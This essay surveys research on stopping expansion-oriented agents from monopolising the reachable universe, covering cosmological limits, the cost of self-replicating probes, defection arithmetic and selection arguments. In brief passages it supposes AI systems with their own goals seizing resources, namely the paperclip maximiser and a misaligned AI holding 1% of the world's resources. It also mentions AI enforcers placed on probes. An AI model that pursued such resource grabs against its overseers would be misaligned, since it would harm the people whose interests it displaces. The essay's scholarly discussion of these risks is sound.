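# How Expansion-Oriented Agents Might Be Kept from Dominating the Reachable Universe: A Singleton, Universal Extinction and Punishment

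## The problem, and what a lasting solution would require

In the study of the very long-term future, the problem of expansion-oriented agents is who ends up with the unclaimed stars and galaxies if some agents want to spread through space as fast as they can and others do not. An agent may be a person, a movement, a civilisation or a machine acting on a goal. An expander is an agent that seeks to occupy as much space and matter as it can.

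Suppose a thousand civilisations live within reach of one another. 990 of them are content with the stars they have, and the other ten send out ships to settle more. Nobody owns the empty galaxies around them, so each galaxy goes to whoever settles and holds it. Given enough time, the ten may hold nearly everything without having fought or outvoted the 990. How bad that is depends on how the ten use the galaxies. The 990 might not mind much if the ten fill them with good lives, but if the ten use each galaxy only as fuel for reaching the next, very little will remain for anyone to value.

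Proposed remedies include punishment, built-in enforcers, negotiated borders, the extinction of every agent capable of expanding, and a single highest authority over everyone, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton. Comparing them first requires some physics, which determines how much there is to take, how few resources someone would need to take it, and how long a remedy would have to hold.

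### How much there is to take

The speed of light limits how far anything can expand. Earth's light cone (strictly, its future light cone) is the region of space and time that light leaving Earth now, or anything slower, could ever reach. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, the gaps between galaxies grow too fast for this light to reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In a static universe, it would eventually reach them all. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years in present-day distances. The galaxies within it make up the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

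The reachable region also shrinks over time. Ord estimates that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, while *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives a figure closer to one. Either way, the yearly loss is a tiny share of the total. On Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable. It consists of 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, held together by gravity.

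Ord takes this as a reason for patience, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the odds of success by one part in five billion. The same numbers are discouraging for anyone trying to restrain expanders, because almost all the galaxies stay within reach for a very long time. If an agreement kept every ship at home for a million years, far longer than any human institution has lasted, the first party to break it could still reach 99.98% of the galaxies reachable today.

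A ship that travels at a constant fraction *f* of light speed gets *f* times as far as light does and so covers *f*³ of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter. A traveller could go at most 8.2 billion light years and still return or send back a report. The sphere of that radius contains an eighth of the reachable volume, about 2 billion galaxies. A home government could send orders beyond it but would never learn whether anybody obeyed them. Most of the reachable universe lies outside this sphere, which is a problem for any scheme of central supervision.

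All of these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy (the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion) keeps a constant density. Measurements agree with this model so far, but Ord notes that rival models remain possible. If the expansion did not keep accelerating, there would be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and no date after which the problem of restraining expanders would end on its own.

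### What it would cost to take it

The usual proposal for settling 20 billion galaxies is to send self-replicating probes rather than a colony fleet to each one. A probe lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself from the local material and sends them on, so one successful landing is enough for a whole galaxy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) tried to work out what it would take for a single solar system to launch such probes at every galaxy within range.

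Their scheme starts on Mercury. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit. About half of the material becomes mirrors and collectors that beam energy back to the mine, so mining speeds up as more are built. Even allowing five years to process each batch and put it in place, and with only a tenth of the energy used for lifting, it takes 31 years to dismantle the planet and surround the Sun with a swarm of collectors. Fixed launchers, probably electromagnetic, then send out the probes, so each probe needs to carry only the fuel for braking at its destination.

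The weight of the part that does the copying matters a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on thirty grams by analogy with living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. They also use 500 tons as a cautious upper bound, taken from a detailed 1980 engineering design. The launch times below are for a project that uses the swarm's entire output.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
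|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title refers to the fusion case, and means six hours of a finished swarm's output, after decades of construction. "Every reachable galaxy" means every galaxy that a coasting probe launched at 80% of light speed can reach, and a coasting probe loses speed as space expands. These probes get about 7.6 billion light years out, which covers roughly a tenth of the volume inside Ord's boundary. The antimatter probes cover about half.

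Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions concern the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. For the fastest probes, they calculate that about 31 launches are needed for one to survive the trip. With ten times as much dangerous dust, the same formula gives some 700 trillion launches for each galaxy. They admit that in such a universe it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, at least without shielding, which they leave out of the calculation.

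Still, only a large error would change the conclusion here. With thirty-gram replicators, a small faction controlling one millionth of a star's collected output could run the whole fusion programme in under 700 years. Even with the 500-ton machine, the programme would take a full swarm 11,400 years, a negligible time when a million years of delay hardly reduces what can be gained. One group with some spare energy and the wish to go could therefore expand on the largest scale without its civilisation's consent or most of its budget.

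### Who expands, and what would count as stopping them

Some expanders want territory for the sake of something else. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example, is an imagined artificial intelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and therefore wants all the metal it can get. A utilitarian might likewise want galaxies in order to fill them with happy people. Other expanders, called locusts in the literature, value only the speed and extent of their own spread. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, explains that this difference affects whether expanders can gain from a deal to slow down. Two agents that both want to use a galaxy can gain from such a deal because neither wants to wreck the galaxy in the race to get there. A locust gains nothing from it, because it would willingly burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly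 sooner.

The division is less firm than it looks. Carlsmith describes a pressure on agents that first want resources as a means to start wanting them for their own sake, since that may be a competitive advantage. Robin Hanson's model of a colonising frontier makes this kind of selection precise and predicts that the fastest spreaders come to make up the frontier. An agent that doesn't want space may also expand out of caution. The motives that Armstrong and Sandberg list include missionary ones, held by religious groups, space enthusiasts, and people who want to spread what they think valuable. They also list fugitives from a dominant power, the dominant power itself if it wants to get ahead of the fugitives, civilisations that want insurance against disaster at home, and civilisations that would leave the universe empty if they could trust everyone else to do the same. In that last case,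 one side's precaution looks to the other like an attack, and both have a reason to expand first.

So the 990 contented civilisations of the opening example may not stay contented once they notice the ten. It also follows that a remedy for expansion has to work even on the beings most inclined to expand, so a theory of why advanced beings would stay at home helps little unless it covers all of them. Armstrong and Sandberg make this point about explanations for the absence of aliens, which tend to assume that every member of every species ends up with the same modest tastes.

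Discussions of a remedy often conflate stopping all expansion with stopping expanders from dominating. Expanders dominate when they hold so large a share of the reachable matter that others have little say in how it is used. A single thirty-gram replicator landing in an empty galaxy would defeat the first aim, but it may be harmless under the second if others hold the neighbouring galaxies or can keep it from spreading further.

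A ban is harder to achieve and also sacrifices more, because it shuts out both the locusts and the settlers who would have done something worthwhile. Carlsmith lists possible constraints (limits on colonisation, reproduction, technical progress and military strength) and finds the prospect frightening, even though he thinks the best futures need a good deal of constraint. Oddly, an authority that wanted to be certain nobody settled the galaxies might have to occupy them all itself.

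### Three tests of stability

An arrangement that works for only a century is not enough, because the universe will remain open to expansion for billions of years. A "stable" arrangement here means one that survives defectors within it, drift in its own aims, and newcomers from outside.

A defector is a member, or a faction within a member, that launches despite the rules. The launch figures and the difficulty of pursuit make defection a severe test for any lasting solution. A fugitive that leaves at close to light speed for the edge of the reachable universe may already be too far away to catch by the time its direction becomes known. Armstrong and Sandberg expect such escapes to be most feasible where a civilisation covers several star systems, since news of the departure then takes years to spread.

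The arrangement itself may drift, as the goals of the officials, machines or institutions that enforce it slowly change without any rebellion. Ord counts this among the main hazards for any civilisation that lasts billions of years, and remarks that after enough change one might say the original civilisation had not survived. How fast drift would happen is uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that direct launches help, because only two or three generations of probes would separate the founders from their most distant colony, leaving few occasions for copying errors or cultural change. This argument addresses only drift between copies, and a single settlement may still change over ten billion years in one galaxy as it thinks and revises its plans. Freezing the arrangement completely is also unattractive. Carlsmith wants an arrangement that can keep learning and correcting itself while still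 constraining the competition, and he leaves open whether that is possible.

Newcomers, who never agreed to anything, may be aliens arriving from elsewhere or a species that evolves on a quiet planet inside the protected region. A solution has to account for newcomers from a volume eight times that of the reachable universe, because by Ord's geometry any civilisation that exists now within 33 billion light years could affect places that Earth's descendants could also affect. There might be little warning. If aliens expand at half the speed of light, the light from their first departure arrives only when their frontier has covered half the distance, and from then on they seem to approach at the full speed of light. Faster expansion would give even less warning.

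This test may be moot. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there is nobody else in the light cone. But when asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met one that had not, he accepted that the restrained one would lose or be drawn into a wasteful arms race. The tests therefore conflict, because the obvious way to deal with defectors is to keep everyone's industry and weapons small, which would leave the region easy for an outsider to conquer.

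### The arithmetic of defection

How reliable would the members have to be? A simple model gives a feel for it. Let there be *N* settlements, each governing itself, and let each have a probability *p* of launching an expansion in any given century. If the settlements are independent of one another, the chance that none of them launches over *T* centuries is

(1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

which for small *p* is very close to *e*^(−*pNT*). The product *pNT* is the number of launches to expect, and safety requires it to be far below one.

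| Settlements | Chance of a launch, per settlement per century | Centuries | Chance that nobody launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 100 million | effectively nil |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100 million | 99% |

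A settlement with a one-in-a-million chance of a launch per century will probably not produce one for a very long time, but a million such settlements are more likely than not to produce at least one within the first century. For 99% confidence that none occurs over 10,000 centuries, *p* must be about one in a trillion. Those 10,000 centuries are the million years in which the reachable universe shrinks by a fiftieth of one percent. The last two rows use ten billion years, by which time four fifths of the galaxies have moved out of reach and the temptation to launch has only begun to fade. A million settlements is also a modest number, given that the Milky Way alone has some 250 billion stars.

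The best-known argument of this form is due to Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Stone is concerned with disasters that start in one place and spread everywhere, including self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would travel at the speed of light. Settling more star systems protects a civilisation from local accidents such as asteroid strikes, but it also multiplies the number of parties who could start a disaster that spreads, and those parties are too far apart to supervise one another. Stone argues that however small the chance for each party, the total becomes "effectively 100%" over enough time and enough star systems. An expander that leaves nothing for anyone else fits this pattern, since it has to get started only once.

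In a comment on the essay, Ord supposes that every planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody, and that survivors can resettle the planets that fail. Going from one planet to about six makes the civilisation much safer, because all six are very unlikely to fail together. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection. At a million planets the risk is about 63% per century, which corresponds to the 37% chance of survival in the table. Ord also thinks we should count independently governed systems rather than people, because a well-run star system can be safe despite its most reckless citizen, but a galaxy may well be only as safe as its most reckless star system.

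However, Stone's conclusion holds only if *p* stays above zero and doesn't shrink too fast. If *p* falls by a constant fraction every century, the expected number of launches is finite even over unlimited time. With a million settlements and a *p* that starts at one in ten billion and falls by 1% per century, there is a 99% chance that no launch ever happens. Ord has long held that indefinite survival requires a steady decline of this kind, and he grants that achieving it becomes a huge challenge when the number of settlements is growing by billions. He also suggests ensuring that very few settlements are capable of a launch. Some could be uninhabited energy farms, and others could be low-technology utopias or virtual worlds whose residents have no access to the machinery outside.

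The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that settlements fail independently. Settlements that share a constitution, a design or a supervising machine tend to hold or fail together. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail at the same moment or none do, *N* drops out of the formula and the chance of no launch becomes (1 − *p*)^*T*. A million settlements with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per century would then have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 centuries, the same as a single settlement. But if they did fail, no loyal neighbours would be left to respond. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* predicts that settling the galaxy will instead produce independent civilisations. Common enforcement is one way to resist that, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses placing a superintelligent enforcer aboard each craft.

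Ignorance about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose a control system is either excellent, with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of failure per settlement per century, or flawed, with a one-in-a-million chance, and nobody can tell which. Putting the average of the two figures into the formula makes a launch within 10,000 centuries look certain. The right answer is about 50%, the chance that the system is flawed. Ord makes the related point that the objective probability of failure has to be tiny, but the designers can be much less certain that they have achieved it. This makes the trillion-to-one figures less absurd than they look, though the designers would still have to build a system that reliable and copy it a million times without making it less so.

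Several people who replied to Stone were unpersuaded. One commenter, Buck, expected that people would send AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. Lukas Finnveden thought that slow interstellar settlement would leave time for very capable AI to find solutions, and doubted that one hostile party could destroy a well-defended civilisation. Stone later explained that the "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

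Finnveden's doubt matters more for expanders than for vacuum decay, which nobody can fight off. If the aim is to prevent domination rather than every launch, the relevant risk is *p* multiplied by the chance that a launch escapes containment. Suppose a million settlements each have a one-in-a-million chance of launching per century, and one launch in a billion escapes. Over 10,000 centuries there would be about ten thousand launches, and the chance that any of them escaped would be about one in a hundred thousand. These settlements are no more trustworthy than the ones that failed within a century under a ban, so all the safety comes from containment. Containment that reliable is plausible only if holding a galaxy is much easier than taking one.

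## The argument that expanders win by selection

Even if somebody does eventually launch, it does not follow that expanders end up with nearly everything. Settlers who would do something worthwhile with a galaxy can build probes too. The case that they would lose anyway borrows from the theory of natural selection and applies it to civilisations and their colonies. It has four premises:

1. Agents differ in how much of their wealth they put into expanding.
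2. Their colonies and successors inherit the difference.
3. Unclaimed territory goes to whoever gets there first, so heavier spending on expansion brings more territory.
4. Nobody stops the heavy spenders.

If all of this holds for long enough, most territory ends up with the descendants of those who devoted the most resources to expanding. The number of generations matters because the effect of selection builds up with each one. Suppose that 1% of settlers are keen expanders who found 10% more daughter colonies per generation than the others do. They make up 1.3% of the total after three generations, 54% after 50, and 99% after 100. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over how many generations it would take to settle the reachable universe.

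### Hanson's model of the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. He wanted to improve the search for extraterrestrial life, which he thought relied too much on astronomers' intuitions about what advanced societies want. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, had reasoned that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have terrible weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle a galaxy. Hanson instead assumes that settlers vary, and asks which ones would be at the outer edge of the settled region after a long time. He makes no assumption about what civilisations want on average.

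The model treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The colony gathers resources for a while, then spends them on launching new seeds towards oases farther out. Faster seeds cost more, and so do harder ones, meaning seeds that better survive collisions with dust and cosmic rays. Let *R* be what a colony has to spend after paying for its launch facility, *C* the cost of one seed, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. The expected number of surviving seeds is then

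*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Staying longer raises *R*, and flying farther raises *A*. If each generation covers a distance *x* and spends a total time *T* on the stay and the flight, the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*.

No one owns the oases ahead of the leading edge. If colonies at the edge each produced more than one surviving seed, some could launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. So the edge is stable only when nobody there can go faster without dying out. Settlers at a stable edge have the highest *x*/*T* compatible with *G* = 1, which means that, on average, one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony.

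In an invented example, patient colonies each found ten daughter colonies 20 light years farther out every 200 years, while hasty colonies found only two at the same distance, but every 120 years. After 12,000 years, the patient settlers have advanced 1,200 light years and the hasty ones 2,000. The patient settlers lose despite having five times as many offspring per generation, because the hasty ones have already taken the oases ahead.

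A colony at the edge therefore converts whatever it can quickly use into seeds, nearly all of which die. It will also use a lot of resources to make each seed more durable. If a seed faces the same danger on every stretch of the route and only one in a trillion gets through, halving the danger lets one in a million through, so the colony would accept using up to a million times the resources per seed. The quality of life inside a colony gives it no advantage in this calculation.

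Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an oasis takes possession of it, because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce a prior claim against craft moving at a large fraction of light speed. This makes the oases a commons, and every user has a reason to take from it before the others do. The outcome would be different if claims were enforceable, because settlers could then travel slowly without losing their oases and use the resources they saved for something else.

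Most of the settled region eventually lies far behind the frontier. Random delays make lineages fall back, and if these stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after the frontier and ignore any oasis that supports only slow growth. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. So, despite the paper's title, the model leaves many resources unused. Hanson even suggests that such a wave may already have passed our part of the galaxy, since a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found no sign of anyone collecting as much as 1% of their light.

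He acknowledges that his analysis leaves out coordination among colonies, gradual drift in what colonists want, and slower waves of settlers with other preferences, who might use what the first wave ignored. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first one's speed, would still cover about half as much volume.

### Life at the edge, and the colonists who stay behind

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson used the model to picture life near the frontier a million years from now. He supposes that by then technology no longer improves much and almost everybody has the same machines. Colonists at the edge spend little on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left it. Those who have fallen somewhat behind take wild risks to catch up. Hanson says that frontier colonists can still find nobility and happiness in such lives. He gives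 at least a 5% chance that all these assumptions together fit at least 5% of our descendants.

Hanson discusses whether anyone could stop the race more fully in the chapter than in the earlier paper. He describes a critical period that begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While growth and invention in the home system are still fast, a later and richer expedition can overrun a rebel colony. Once both slow down, this becomes much harder, because the pursuers have no better ships and the rebels have a lead. After enough colonists of different kinds have got far enough away, threats and rewards from the centre stop working. Hanson allows one exception, a strong central government that kept every colonist's character nearly uniform for a million years. Such a government could make settlement as slow as it liked.

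He also revises the picture of a burnt-out interior. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources, at oases far behind the edge, to colonists who stop expanding and develop the place. A few are enough, because a developed oasis can resettle its neighbours, and on Hanson's assumptions an invader would use more resources than it gained. The regions behind the front would then be full of life, descended from whichever leading lineages left people there. Selection works only weakly against leaving colonists behind, and Hanson expects the habits of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary, so winning the race through speed no longer determines how the territory is used.

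### Losing without a fight

Competition could also strip out what people value even if nobody expands into space. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two scenarios, neither of which he offers as a forecast. In one, people become uploads, working copies of human minds on computers. Uploads begin to outsource mental tasks to specialists, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking lose ground to more efficient competitors. The resulting economy may be more intricate than any today and contain nobody who is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious, but competition has left no room for love, games, art or conversation, and they spend their lives on drab, repetitive work.

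Bostrom calls agents who keep such interests eudaemonic. Rivals could outcompete them by gradually taking everything they own, until they die out. Or the eudaemonic agents could keep everything they own, and perhaps their numbers too, while their share of total wealth shrinks towards nothing. Secure property rights would help against robbery, but more efficient agents would still usually reach unclaimed galaxies first. This is what happens to the 990 contented civilisations in the opening example. Bostrom still counts it as a disaster because the eudaemonic agents could have done good with the space.

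The argument would fail if no keen expanders ever arose. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. But minds also change as they learn, grow up and acquire new abilities, and checking a copy against its original doesn't prevent this. Preventing such changes might take a completely static society, which he finds undesirable in itself. It would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. Bostrom instead proposes a singleton.

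If 99% of civilisations lost the urge to expand as they grew rich, the frontier would still consist of the other 1%. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes roughly this loss of urge to explain why we see no aliens. It collects evidence that wealth goes with cooperation, such as wealthy people returning misdelivered money more often than poor people. Such evidence concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out the exceptions that selection would favour.

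### Racing first and enjoying later

In a 2012 reply to Hanson, Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, questioned whether the fastest expanders must care only about expanding. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time, one of Locusts and one of Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the two would be almost equally fast, because the Eudaimonians can race at nearly full speed until they hold the most distant galaxies within reach, and then start creating those lives.

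The Eudaimonians are slower because each of their probes carries an extra instruction to stop racing one day and do something good. Any probe has to carry star maps and a vast store of engineering knowledge, so Shulman guesses that the instruction might add a billionth to the stored data, which is itself a small part of the probe. He arrives at a slowdown of perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts have travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light year behind, about 600 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Random differences in the spacing of stars would have a much larger effect than this lag.

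In an endless universe, even this handicap would let the faster probes eventually enclose the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. Shulman answers that reachable space is finite. Geometry shows how small the handicap has to be. Suppose both sides set out at the same moment from homes *d* light years apart, travelling at nearly the speed of light, with one side slower by a fraction *ε*. The slower side arrives first everywhere inside a sphere of radius about *d*/(2*ε*), whose near edge lies halfway between the two homes. The table uses Shulman's example of homes ten light years apart and Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years.

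| Slowdown | Lag after ten billion light years | Share of the reachable universe where the slower side arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 49.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light year | 44% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light years | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light years | 3 parts in 100 billion |

So Shulman's guess of a trillionth gives the Eudaimonians almost exactly half, but a handicap a thousand times larger, still tiny by ordinary standards, would leave them with almost nothing. The table leaves out luck, so it understates their share. A lag of ten light years may matter little when two probes pick different stars in the same galaxy, but luck is less likely to make up a lag of 10,000 light years.

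A head start would also help the slower side. If both sides launch from the same place, the slower side can stay ahead all the way to Ord's limit by leaving six days early if it is slower by one part in a trillion, or 16,500 years early if it is slower by one part in a million.

Shulman expects the instruction to survive the journey because machines can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Error correction deals with copying mistakes but does less to address Bostrom's worry about minds that learn, and a probe able to develop a galaxy would presumably have to learn.

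The Eudaimonians would burn some resources while expanding, whenever the extra speed gained them more than they burned. They would stop burning resources as the empty territory ran out, while Locusts left behind the front would keep dismantling whole solar systems for a tiny chance of helping the front advance.

Hanson agreed in the comments that a group controlling a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of whatever remains unburnt, provided it first competes as aggressively as everyone else and uses an oasis only after the frontier has moved far beyond it. But he wrote that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

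Another commenter wondered who would spend resources on creating happiness billions of light years away. The reply was that launching requires mobilising huge resources, and that Locust probes are a poor cause to rally people around. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures weaken this reply, since a faction with a millionth of a star's output could launch without rallying anybody.

### Whether selection favours the selfish or the patient

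Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) makes a more general version of the same argument. People often fear that evolution will strip away kindness and leave only self-interest. Christiano thinks evolution has favored self-interest because of the limits of the creatures that have evolved so far. Animals don't reason backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiply are those with a direct drive to do so. Humans plan better, but children inherit their parents' values only roughly, and a foundation has to hire its staff from the same population as everyone else. Agents who could plan far ahead and pass on their values exactly would all gather resources first, whatever they meant to do with them later, so selection would not favor selfish values over generous ones.

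Selection would still favour patience. Investors who can wait earn higher returns, and people who care about how the next century is governed will use their influence to shape that government instead of using it in today's disputes. Christiano concludes that the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will be the most influential then, and that preferences about one's own life will eventually die out.

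Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that strategic altruists may survive but doubts that they would prevail. Corporations and wealthy people already plan well enough to keep power, and he doesn't see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years would also have as much reason to be patient as any altruist. Tomasik therefore expects altruism to remain a minority value. He generally distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, and starts by assuming that the future mix of egoists and altruists will resemble the mix among powerful people today.

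Tomasik's point about long lives seems right, and patient agents are not necessarily good in any case. A paperclip maximiser, for example, can wait as long as it has to. Even the colonists in Hanson's model have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the frontier.

Christiano later gave the idea that good agents can copy whatever works a name, the strategy-stealing assumption. His 2019 essay of that title starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI with its own goals controls 1%. If humans can match any strategy open to the AI, they can hope to control the use of about 99% of the universe's resources. Carlsmith points out that the matching would fail if burning galaxies made locusts faster, since nobody with a use for the galaxies would want to burn them. Given the geometry above, even a 1% advantage in speed would be overwhelming, but Carlsmith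 treats it as an open empirical question whether burning a galaxy would give them one.

### Scruples that cannot wait

Jim Buhler argues in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilisations with the most territory will tend to hold the more expansionist values. This form of the selection claim is hard to deny, but Buhler is unsure how strong the tendency is. Selection could happen between civilisations or among the factions within one, and he expects selection among factions to matter far more unless a civilisation fixes its values early.

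Some commenters thought selection would have only a small effect. One called selection between civilisations extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, arguing that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more grasping than average. Another pointed out that with efficient enough engines, even a mildly expansionist civilisation would travel at close to the speed of light, and a more expansionist one could hardly go faster.

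Buhler grants that racing first and enjoying later may work for people who want to fill galaxies with something, but he argues elsewhere that it works less well for people who want to prevent something. For example, a group that values pleasure and minds suffering would expect careless expansion to cause some amount of suffering for every ten units of value it creates, so it would spend time and resources on reducing that amount. A group that values pleasure but has nothing it wants to prevent could leave at once.

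The concerned group can wait until the race is over to make happy people, but it must avoid wars with strangers and prevent suffering in the minds that run its probes from the start, because those harms would happen during the race. Its members could instead join the faster group and press for caution from inside, but they would slow the project down, and Buhler expects the project to gradually shed them.

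I think this handicap is only partly real, or at least that its size depends on timing. A civilisation that works out how to build a humane probe before anybody starts racing has to do that work only once. On Ord's figures, a thousand years of preparation would lose it about 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies. If a rival is already on its way, the same delay could lose it nearly all of them.

One reply to Buhler draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that knowledge keeps growing only in societies with values such as tolerance and respect for truth. If so, civilisations that expand successfully would have to be good at correcting their mistakes, including moral ones. This may give decent civilisations an advantage while there are still important things to discover. But at the frontier Hanson describes, technology has almost stopped improving, so the advantage would have faded.

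In 2026 Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, used a small game to show how caring about the damage can be a weakness. Players A and B compete for a prize. A gets 3 for winning, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 for winning and nothing otherwise. A moves first and can gamble, surrender or pass. Gambling gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

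B would gamble if given the turn, since a 60% chance of 3 is better than a 50% chance. A can foresee this. Surrendering is worth 2 to A, gambling 1.8 and passing 1.2, so A surrenders at once. B wins because A cares about avoiding ruin and finds B's victory acceptable, even though B's weapons are no better than A's.

### How much would burn

Commenters on Wei Dai's post also discussed whether an uncoordinated race would waste much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that it would not, because a very small fraction of resources is enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed. Wei Dai countered that the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light, so anyone who wants to beat a rival can always use more energy to go faster. Another participant objected that this argument needed numbers, since adding nines to 99.99...%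 of light speed soon stops making a meaningful difference.

Rough estimates support Greenblatt. On a trip of ten billion light years, going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed saves about 90 million years, and going to 99.99% saves another 9 million, a tenth as much. Each extra nine roughly triples the energy needed per kilogram. If the probe has to brake, each nine also roughly triples the launch mass, even for an ideal rocket, so the total energy rises about tenfold.

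Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest programme, using thirty-gram replicators, took 2.3 hours of a star's energy output. On this idealised scaling, adding five more nines to the probes' speed as a fraction of light speed would raise that to 26 years, a tiny part of the billions of years a star like the Sun shines. Dust could enormously increase the energy needed, however, because a faster probe hits each grain harder. Expanders would still be tempted to add another nine, since arriving slightly earlier can decide who gets the galaxy.

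Wei Dai then argued that a competitor could send more ships instead of faster ones, including warships, and offered a model of the waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and can burn any part of it in competing for a second. If they burn *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending, so A ends up with

(0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub> / (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

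In equilibrium, each burns 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns. Together they burn a quarter of the two galaxies, then split the new one evenly, which they could have done without burning anything.

The proportion lost depends on how large the prize is compared with what the players can burn. If the same two players competed for a thousand galaxies in a single round, they would burn their entire home galaxy, only a tenth of a percent of the total. The waste becomes serious if each newly won galaxy serves as fuel for the next round. Wei Dai's case for heavy losses therefore depends on colonists having to cross the universe in many hops and having a quick way to use up a star, perhaps by turning its matter into energy with small black holes. If one solar system can reach every galaxy directly, most galaxies are final destinations, and only a locust or a war would give anyone a reason to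 burn them.

One participant in the exchange had thought that uncoordinated settlement would probably waste most of our galaxy's resources, but after looking into it lowered the probability to about 30%. The participant noted that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost and are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for instance if settlers used up most of the starlight emitted during the race but left the stars alone. The participant also thought that settlers could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, which leaves little opportunity for locust-like values to evolve, though this is less certain for travel between galaxies.

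### Which expanders would win

The selection argument is strongest when applied to people who stay at home. If nobody enforces claims to empty galaxies, those who never launch will lose their chance at most of them, whatever the winners are like. The further claim that the winners must be locusts is much weaker. If expansion takes only two or three generations of probes, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, selection has little time to change anyone's character. The galaxies go to those who launch early and in numbers, travel at close to the maximum speed and keep their aims intact on the way, which utilitarians and paperclip maximisers could do as well as locusts. If expansion takes hundreds of hops, small differences in speed and thrift would compound, and Hanson's hard-living frontier becomes a much better guide to what the winners are like.

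The fuel may also be a smaller loss than the galaxies. If locusts make up half of the first wave and hold what they reach, half of the galaxies are wasted even if the launches use almost no fuel. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the value of the future, because defenders would have about an 80% chance of being able to hold their territory. The 80% figure is also a guess, and the estimate assumes that defenders are in place.

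The number of hops also affects when a remedy would have to act. If there are only a few, the aims of the first probes largely determine the outcome, and a remedy that arrives after the launch can change little. If there are many, a good first launch is not enough, because somebody has to keep the aims at the frontier from changing for as long as the frontier moves.

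## A single highest authority: the singleton

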